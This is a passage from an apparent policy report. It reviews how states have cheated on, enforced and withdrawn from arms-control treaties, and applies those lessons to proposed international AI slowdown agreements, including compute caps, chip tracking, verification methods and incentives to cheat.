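Accusations without such pressure have achieved much less. Decades of accusations never settled the dispute over biological weapons. From 2010 to 2020 the reports found Russia in breach of the CFE Treaty, but this did not change its conduct. Russia also deployed a missile banned by the INF Treaty despite the public accusation in 2014. The Obama administration considered economic and military responses, but Koch and colleagues found no public sign that it had adopted any by 2015. In 2018, four years after the accusation, the Trump administration decided to pursue a new nuclear cruise missile for ships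 and submarines, partly in response to the Russian missile. This was close to what Iklé called a restorative measure.

Some accusations failed because other countries did not believe them. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts writes that many allies concluded that the United States could not keep its evidence straight. The Clinton administration later failed to persuade critics that a factory it had bombed in Sudan was making chemical weapons. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States presented satellite images of Iraqi trucks and wrongly claimed that the trucks were mobile weapons laboratories (Chayes 2006, *Arms Control and Verification*). Roberts adds that allies may find it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

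### When governments keep the evidence to themselves

A government that wants to persuade others that a state cheated may have to reveal how it found out. A photograph can show how much detail its satellites can see, and a quotation from a private conversation can expose an informant. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that this risk often stops governments from revealing violations they would like to expose. They propose sharing the intelligence with an international organisation that can keep it secret and act on it.

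International inspectors need shared intelligence because, as Chayes points out, they usually can't afford their own satellites and have to buy time on others. A cheating state may know when the satellite will pass and stop its forbidden work until it has gone. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes shared intelligence as critical to effective verification, though it creates risks for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors.

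Carnegie and Carson studied data on all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it became better at protecting secrets, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The IAEA also gained wider inspection rights in the 1990s, which may explain some of the fall. But secret evidence also gives the governments that supply it influence over the inspectors, and it does little to convince the public, whose support Iklé thought was necessary for a strong response.

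Governments may also hide a violation to protect the treaty. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson model an enforcer that has detected a violation by one state and must decide whether to tell another. If the enforcer can punish the violator enough to make it stop, disclosure reassures the second state and helps organise the punishment. If the enforcer can't stop the violator, the second state learns only that cheating is more common than it thought, or that a neighbour has become more dangerous. It may then break the rules too, which would fit Kaplow's finding about the spread of violations in the NPT.

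Declassified documents on nuclear proliferation support the model. American leaders hid violations when they thought the programme was irreversible and likely to lead other countries to follow. Otherwise they shared what they knew. The public record may therefore leave out some cases where enforcement looked hopeless. Carnegie and Carson warn that frequent secrecy can undermine confidence that anyone is enforcing the rules.

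### Where compliance returned

Most of the governments that gave way stood to lose something their accuser controlled. South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection, so the United States could threaten a loss greater than anything they expected to gain from a bomb. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on strategic arms, and the radar was worth so little to it that even a moderate penalty could outweigh the benefit. Iran accepted limits in 2015, when it faced broad sanctions and could expect relief in return.

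These conditions were missing in Germany in the 1930s. Hitler valued rearmament far more than anything Britain and France threatened to withhold, and by then they preferred not to confront him. Force could destroy weapons without the violator's consent, as it did in Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War, but it did not create the trust needed to end the dispute there.

Most of the governments that gave way were much weaker than the United States. Krasnoyarsk is the only major dispute here in which a state got a rival of similar strength to undo a clear violation. Even then it took six years and a new Soviet leader, and the radar was still unfinished.

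## When do states leave openly instead of cheating?

A government that no longer wants to observe a limit can avoid being accused of a violation by leaving the agreement lawfully. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on arms agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. The Russian government's greater ability to keep secrets can explain only part of this difference, because Russia has also publicly suspended one treaty and withdrawn from another.

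### What each way out costs

| Way out | Warning for the other side | Cost to reputation | Freedom gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cheating | None until detection | High if exposed | Limited by the need to hide |
| Suspension | Immediate, but the state's plans are unclear | Varies, because others often dispute its legality | As much as the state chooses to take |
| Withdrawal | The notice period | Usually lower than for cheating | Full, once the notice period ends |
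| Expiry | A date known years ahead | Low | Full |

Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties* why withdrawing usually harms a state less than getting caught cheating. If a state breaks a treaty, the other parties may lawfully stop complying in return. If it withdraws by the rules, they can't penalise it under the treaty, though they can still hold it responsible for earlier violations and impose sanctions unrelated to the treaty. But a state that withdraws loses its say in how the treaty develops, which it would keep if it stayed and cheated.

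The main attraction of cheating is that the other side stays bound. Suppose that a government has already decided to build a forbidden weapon. It does better by cheating than by leaving if

(*r* − *h*) × *n* > *p*

where *r* is the yearly value of its rival's continued restraint, *h* is the yearly cost of hiding the weapon, *n* is the number of years it expects to stay hidden, and *p* is the extra penalty for being caught instead of leaving openly. The numbers below are illustrative.

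| Situation | *r* | *h* | *n* | Gain from secrecy | *p* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's restraint is valuable and the weapon is easy to hide | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 | Cheat |
| Rival's restraint is valuable but the weapon is hard to hide | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Leave |
| Rival's restraint is worth little | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | Leave |

Russia's conduct under the INF Treaty resembles the first row. In 2007 President Putin said Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty unless other countries joined it. Russia could have left with six months' notice, but that would have freed the United States to put missiles back in Europe. Instead it stayed in and, according to the United States, secretly developed the 9M729 missile.

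### What a withdrawal clause requires

Most arms treaties let a party withdraw only under certain conditions. The ABM Treaty required a party to decide, before withdrawing, that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Only the withdrawing state judged whether such events had occurred, so the test had little legal force, though it did oblige a government to claim publicly that something serious had changed.

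The state must also give its reasons for withdrawing. Helfer found that very few treaties of other kinds require this, and that a typical notice of withdrawal is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Under the ABM Treaty, the notice had to describe the extraordinary events that led to the withdrawal. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines requires a "full explanation" of the reasons.

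Finally, the withdrawal takes effect only after a notice period.

| Treaty | Notice period |
|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | 2 years |
| ABM Treaty, INF Treaty, START | 6 months |
| Landmine convention | 6 months, or until the end of any war the state is fighting |
| NPT, BWC, New START | 3 months |

Most of these periods are short compared with those in other treaties. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed notice periods in 86 international agreements. Four months would be at the 28th percentile among these, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), so most of the agreements required longer notice than the NPT does. When a treaty implies a right to leave but sets no notice period, the default under international law is 12 months (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016, *Exit Clauses*).

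The short notice periods in arms treaties are surprising. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports a finding by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos that notice periods tend to be longer where members are tempted to break the rules. Governments may accept less warning in arms treaties because they fear being bound by a limit while a threat grows.

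Whether the notice period is long enough depends on how fast each side can build. Suppose a state needs two years to build a forbidden force after leaving, and its rival, starting when notice is given, needs three years to offset it. Three months' notice would leave the rival nine months late, while two years' notice would give it a year to spare. This assumes the departing state does not start early. Under the NPT, a member can lawfully build civilian nuclear plants, leave with three months' notice and turn them to military use, so most of the work may be finished before it gives notice.

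If withdrawal takes a long time, the government may also change before it is complete. The United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, but members could not withdraw in the agreement's first three years, and leaving then took another 12 months (Huikuri 2023). The exit took effect one day after the 2020 presidential election, and the United States rejoined under the new president within months.

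### How often do states leave?

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. The withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties. Of 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member through withdrawal. Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member, including 14 percent of those concluded from 1945 to 1949.

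Many of these withdrawals were routine. In some organisations, for example, a state that ratifies a revised convention automatically leaves the old one. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted only cases in which one state left while the others remained bound, and found 572 from 1945 to 2010, or one for every 130 ratifications.

Both counts leave out treaties between two states, such as the ABM Treaty and New START, so they are a poor guide to how often military rivals leave. The rate of cheating is unknown, so it can't be compared with either count.

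### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. Russia was complying with the treaty. Perkovich writes that American officials wanted to be free to build defences against missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea, and that some of the treaty's opponents had long hoped for a world where defences would dominate.

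The United States had little reason to cheat on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It could not have hidden a field of interceptor silos, and it had little need to keep Russia from building a missile defence. It broke ground for silos in Alaska two days after the notice period for withdrawal ended. By 2017 it had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed, but they were part of a nationwide defence, which the treaty had banned.

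The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did little immediate diplomatic damage. Putin called the decision a mistake, but signed a new treaty on strategic warheads with Bush in May 2002. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never entered into force. The longer-term damage may have been greater. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, designed to evade missile defences, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

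### Five countries leave the landmine ban

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. They were the first members to withdraw. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they argued they might need mines to defend against a Russian attack.

Russia never joined the convention, so these countries did not lose any Russian restraint by leaving. Keeping their mines secret would also have defeated part of the purpose, since a minefield can deter an invasion only if the invader expects it.

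Ukraine also wanted to be free of the mine ban convention, but it could not lawfully leave because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. This rule was meant to keep states bound when they are most tempted to use mines. Because of it, Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention instead of withdrawing. Other members objected that the convention does not permit suspension.

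### New START after the suspension and after the expiry

Russia could have left New START with three months' notice. Instead, it suspended the treaty in February 2023 and promised to keep to its limits. This kept American inspectors out during the war in Ukraine, while the United States stayed under the same limits.

Russia probably came close to keeping its promise to observe the warhead limit. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that it could not confirm Russian compliance during 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year, but was highly confident that there had been no large-scale breach. Losing inspections therefore made small violations harder to rule out, but American intelligence could still rule out a large one.

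New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, so it had to end in February 2026. Putin proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for another year. President Trump declined and called for a broader agreement that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). In March 2026 the association still described an increase in deployed weapons as a possibility. But neither government now has to disclose its numbers, so the lack of a known increase is weak evidence that both have stayed within the old limits.

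Rivals have sometimes kept to arms limits for years without a treaty in force. After SALT I expired in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they would keep observing it. They also broadly observed SALT II, which never took effect, although each accused the other of violations. The United States deliberately exceeded the SALT II limits in November 1986. Either side can end this kind of informal restraint without notice.

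### Does leaving harm later cooperation?

Schmidt tested this with the first exit from each treaty, 222 in all, comparing countries that belonged to the treaty with countries that did not, before and after the exit. Over the following seven years, members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the state that left than they otherwise would have. Non-members showed no similar decline.

Schmidt argues that withdrawal damages a state's relations with the countries directly affected, rather than giving it a general reputation for unreliability. If reputation were the cause, non-members should have become more cautious too, because they also knew about the exit. When France left NATO's agreement on the status of foreign forces in 1966, its allies already knew of its plans but were still angry and wanted to punish it. Exits that attracted more attention did more damage, and only exits from security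 and economic agreements reduced cooperation on other subjects.

The comparison with non-members helps rule out a general loss of interest in treaties, which should have reduced the departing government's agreements with everyone. It is less able to rule out a quarrel with the treaty's members that caused both the exit and the later decline. The measure also counts minor and major agreements equally.

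### Do exit terms make agreements stronger or weaker?

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, argues that well-designed exit terms help agreements last. In her sample, 70 percent of agreements have a withdrawal clause and 19 percent have an escape clause, which lets a member set aside an obligation temporarily. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause, or end date.

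These terms work as insurance. Suppose a state expects a ten-year limit to be worth 3 a year, but sees a 20 percent chance that a new threat will make it worth −15 a year. If the state can't leave, the limit is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 150 = −6, so it won't sign. If it can leave after one bad year, the limit is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 15 = 21. An end date offers similar protection. Koremenos's earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states were more likely to set an end date when the future was more uncertain and they were more risk-averse.

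A right to withdraw also lets the other side leave. Helfer warns that if leaving is too easy, states will do it whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners will invest less in an agreement that might not last. In arms control, those partners could keep factories ready for a breakout. A long notice period is a compromise. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that it should attract members, because they keep the right to leave and are also protected against others leaving suddenly.

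Koremenos's figures show that governments value exit terms, but not that these terms improve compliance. Some states have cheated on treaties they were free to leave, which suggests that an open exit is not a good substitute for cheating. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme under a treaty it could have left with three months' notice. North Korea and Syria could also have left the NPT lawfully when they began their secret programmes, but leaving would have alerted their enemies and deprived them of the cover that membership gave them.

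In a laboratory experiment that Helfer describes, people playing a prisoner's dilemma could leave for a fixed payment. The researchers expected cooperators to leave more often, since they earned less, but defectors left more often. Allowing states to leave a treaty may therefore remove some that would otherwise cheat. However, players who left were no longer affected by what the others did, while a state that leaves an arms treaty still faces its rival's weapons.

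Easy exit can also increase defection. Without a withdrawal clause, the United States would probably have kept complying with the ABM Treaty for longer or pressed Russia harder to amend it, because it could not have built its missile defence in secret. But leaving out a withdrawal clause does not reliably keep states in. The Soviet Union and several of its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, although its constitution had no such clause. When they came back a few years later, the organisation treated them as members who had merely been inactive.

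## How far does an AI slowdown resemble the agreements in this record?

No state has signed an AI slowdown agreement, so the arms control record can be compared only with proposals. The two most detailed proposals differ on what to slow.

### What the proposals would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty against building AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears such a system would cause human extinction.

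The draft agreement mainly limits the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so training it would have broken the ban. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored site. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. States would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement, possibly for decades.

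*AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, describes a different design, a scenario called Plan A in which the two countries delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor, both governments would control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move almost all of them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. AI would keep improving up to a limit that the two countries raised together, with a pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. Plan A lets the number of chips grow and tries to slow progress in algorithms, while Scher and colleagues would restrict both.

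Some company leaders want a milder slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has so far committed only to the evaluators.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

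Governments have agreed on much less than a slowdown. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account called for keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned such an agreement.

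On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could become a basis for monitoring, but none of these initiatives would yet cap chips or training.

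### Telling weapons from civilian goods

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why states have limited some dual-use technologies and not others. It considers two factors. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, which depends on a technology's physical features, how it is developed, where armies deploy it and how quickly a civilian version can be converted to military use. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. A deal needs closer monitoring when the uses look alike, and inspectors will see more that is unrelated to the deal when the technology is widely used.

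| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites | Inspection is risky, but states need less of it: warships, tanks, aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need close inspection but can usually tolerate it: nuclear and chemical technology | A "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites from 1970 |

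Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies as 29 cases because some technologies moved between categories. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an arms agreement, the BWC, which has no means of verification.

Satellites show how a technology can move into the dead zone. Early military satellites looked and behaved differently from civilian ones, and the superpowers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing sensitive information.

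Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites. Missiles later went into silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make SALT I possible, along with the better satellites that Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

The pattern is very neat, partly because Vaynman and Volpe already knew which talks had succeeded when they chose the dates at which technologies changed category. They date the change in rockets to 1970, two years before SALT I. But intelligence reports from the time support their account of both rockets and satellites.

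In "Dual Use Deception", Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect AI to fall in the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal too much about other systems. They expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". The difference between a military and a civilian AI system may lie deep in its code, and a state that let inspectors read that code could expose many of its other weapons and products.

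This prediction goes beyond their evidence, which leaves out technologies that mainly improve other weapons, such as microprocessors. AI is largely a technology of that kind. The prediction is also about limits on military AI, whereas a slowdown agreement would limit all frontier training, so inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for military or civilian use. Such an agreement would resemble a ban between the wars on making any motor vehicle, which would have been easy to monitor but ruinously expensive.

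However, the same problem arises inside the data centre. The proposals let companies keep running existing models, and the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart in buildings that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use such technologies instead of what they possess. The reported understanding on military decisions in Shenzhen is a rule of this type. But other states may learn of a violation only after it has done harm.

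### Power and government

A shift in power is a serious danger for an AI agreement because progress in AI may cause one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text from the company's codebase after the first stage of training. The models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This is one company's measure and doesn't cover later training, but Amodei also thinks progress has sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next AI. If a few months' lead could become decisive, the side that expected to fall behind would have a reason to act early.

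A working agreement would slow this shift, whereas the CFE Treaty could not limit NATO's enlargement. But the United States and China want different balances of AI capability. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. According to Astral Codex Ten, the designers of Plan A think China would accept a deal partly because an enforced tie is better than losing. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead, while Amodei hopes that pacing can preserve it. China would resent a deal that preserved the lead, as Japan resented its six-to-ten ratio, and a tie would give the United States a reason to leave. Raising a common ceiling in small steps would reduce the danger of either side leaving, as long as both governments thought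 the next step was worth waiting for.

Type of government is a weaker guide to compliance. American companies would find it harder than Chinese ones to hide a large violation, but a new American president could abandon the agreement openly. The difference in secrecy would shrink if the United States moved frontier AI into a classified government project. The finding about personalist leaders comes only from nuclear programmes, so it is a poor guide to how Xi Jinping would treat a limit on AI.

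### What counting chips can show

Chips are the part of AI most like battleships. Few companies can design the best ones, and few factories can make them. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power station produces. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

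This makes AI much easier to monitor than biological weapons, but a small hidden share of the chips could still matter. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. A reader discussing *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. The central estimate, before allowing for later detection, equals 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, these chips could in principle complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour and one of 10²⁶ in two days.

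Tracing 98.5 percent of chips therefore cannot enforce a cap on the size of a single run. The AI Futures Project argues instead that the hidden chips would be tolerable because research also takes a lot of computation. It calculates that a secret project with so small a share of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That calculation is uncertain, and the group says its own members had different intuitions about it.

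### When better algorithms do the work

Algorithms and model weights are much harder to track than chips. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with access can copy them. An inspector who counted every chip correctly could still miss a better training method.

Recent evidence suggests this gap is large. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

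A cap at 10²⁶ would therefore have missed most of these models. The cap of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose is 100 times lower, so Kaplan's figure does not show that it is already too loose. But any fixed cap becomes looser as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes *C* operations today will fit under a limit of *L* after

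*years* = log(*C* ÷ *L*) ÷ log *g*

Estimates of *g* vary widely. Scher and colleagues use 3, based on data through 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025. The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until the model fits under the ban (10²⁴) | Years until it escapes monitoring (10²²) |
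|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The highest estimates are doubtful. A reader of the same post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected that these estimates depend on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient algorithms with huge amounts of computation.

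A cap would probably also slow algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the computation needed at large scale by a factor of 10 to 50. But Epoch AI also describes DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained under American export controls in 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 4 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips ran at 40 percent of full speed.

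Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, even if the final run is small. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) likewise treats spending on compute as a source of better algorithms, although its model rules out runaway progress from software alone. A limit on the total number of chips would therefore slow algorithmic progress more than a limit on the size of each run.

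Forum users disagreed about what Anthropic's figure means for such limits. backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train dangerous models, which would undermine Plan A. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, but not all, so the strongest may have used more.

Scher and colleagues want to close the gap by banning the research. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would monitor these people through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, because it probably employed tens of thousands of people, yet outsiders learned its scale only from defectors.

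Plan A would slow some algorithmic research but keep the results public. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic wanted to make spreading new methods a crime, because a published breakthrough could let many people build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another participant asked what would keep the deal stable if only the US and Chinese governments had such a method, since each could use it in secret. The critic answered that restricting publication would at least buy time.

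### What inspectors would learn

Counting chips reveals fairly little about how a company builds its models, but checking what the chips are doing can reveal much more. The table compares the main methods that Scher and Thiergart discuss.

| Method | What it could show | What the host might expose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips have not moved | The site's size and layout | The host has to admit inspectors |
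| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Little else | Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Measuring power use | Whether chips are training a model | Little | A state could disguise the pattern |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | Whether the declaration is true | Code and data | Both sides must trust the computers that repeat it |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | The groups cannot easily train a large model together | Little, since inspectors need no code | New methods may need less communication |
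| A secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip is doing the declared work | Little, if the processor is secure | Engineers still have to develop it and prevent tampering |

Limiting the speed of data links between groups of chips is one of the more promising verification methods. Chips training a model together exchange huge amounts of data, but a model answering questions mostly sends out text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. Like the X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory, this would address one question, whether the groups are training a model together, without revealing much else.

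In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of these methods needed years of research. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the monitoring technology for Plan A was still one to two years away. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without other countries' help. Until such technology works, governments would have to rely more on inspectors, which would make the transparency-security tradeoff worse.

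The tradeoff already affects inspections that a company has invited. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic would worry far more about a Chinese inspector than it does about METR.

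A neutral inspectorate could keep such details from the other side, but after UNSCOM, governments might doubt that it would. Leaving military data centres out of routine inspection would be riskier than the 2015 nuclear deal's similar exception for Iran's military bases. Inspectors could still request access to those bases, which were of limited use for making a bomb without the nuclear material that inspectors were monitoring elsewhere. A large data centre could do the forbidden training by itself.

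The risk of exposing secrets is therefore a strong obstacle to any deal that requires knowing what the chips are doing, and a weaker one to a deal that requires only counting and locating them. The second kind of deal would be easier to accept but would not solve the problem of better algorithms.

### The prize for cheating, and the response to it

Germany and North Korea gained large advantages from cheating because nothing else could replace what their treaties denied them. Superintelligence might offer an even larger advantage. A government that believes the first country to build it will dominate all the others has a stronger incentive to cheat than almost any party in the record had. The incentive is much weaker if the government expects AI to improve gradually and rivals to copy each advance within months. Experts disagree about which forecast is right.

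The likely response to a violation is not reassuring either. The other side's obvious response is to resume its own development, but this only restores the competition, and Iklé thought restoring the earlier balance was a weak deterrent. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions, followed if necessary by action to disrupt the forbidden project. Disrupting a Chinese or American project could mean a confrontation between nuclear powers. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to withhold as a sanction.

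Plan A would place each side's newest computers where the other could reach them, to deter either side from leaving. But it would let both sides accumulate far more chips. *Additional research for Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's objection that these chips would be "dry tinder", because a government could use them for forbidden research as soon as the agreement collapsed. A smaller stock of chips would slow a breakout.

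### Where the analogy with arms breaks down

Scher and colleagues use nuclear arms control as one model for controlling AI, and the comparison works quite well for chips. Like uranium enrichment plants, advanced chip factories are few, expensive and difficult to replace. But the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas physics sets a minimum on the material a bomb needs. Nuclear technology also has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's economy or armed forces. Inspectors of AI could learn much more, because AI may soon be part of most of both.

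Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled the battleships and missiles in earlier treaties, but arms control has covered private industry before. The CWC lets inspectors into thousands of civilian chemical plants, and the chemical industry pressed for rules to protect its trade secrets. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspection could reassure Moscow. Companies may help start an agreement, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have proposed limits. Their support could weaken if the limits began to favour a competitor.

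AI's commercial value is harder for an agreement to accommodate. Giving up nerve gas cost the chemical industry almost nothing, but an AI slowdown could delay medicines and economic growth that people badly want. Plan A's designers reply that AI development would still be very fast under their slowdown. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes a scenario in which the economy roughly doubles every year. If that happens, governments could share enormous gains while observing the limits. Without that growth, they would have less reason to stay in the agreement, having given up some of AI's benefits.

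The most hopeful difference is that a forbidden AI could harm the country that built it. Suppose a state gains 10 from cheating if it controls the system and loses 90 if it doesn't. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below 10 percent. A leader who puts that chance at 5 percent expects to gain 5 by cheating, while one who puts it at 20 percent expects to lose 10. Two governments that both put it at 20 percent would need much less inspection than the nuclear powers did.

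That calculation is right only if holding back removes the danger. A leader who expects the rival to build the system anyway may prefer to build it first, even if both states would be safer if neither built it. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop. Danger to the user has not reliably prevented cheating, either. The Soviet Union made weapons from smallpox and plague, although an epidemic could have spread back to its own people.

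## How long could an AI slowdown agreement hold?

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted might have to last for decades, and Plan A includes a full pause of about five years. Two governments could want to keep such an agreement at first but abandon it later. A country with more chips can cheat faster, and the world's stock of chips may keep growing during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two countries could keep a pause going in these conditions.

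### Catching up in secret

The model has a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. They pause once the leader's AI can automate machine learning engineering. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. At full speed, the leader would have needed another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

If the follower secretly resumes work, it advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up ideas the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. In a simplified version where the gap is 100 units, the follower begins by closing 16.7 units a month, 13.3 through diffusion and 3.4 through its own research. When half the gap is left, diffusion contributes only 6.7, for a total of about 10. Catching up therefore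 takes 12 months instead of the six it would take at the initial pace.

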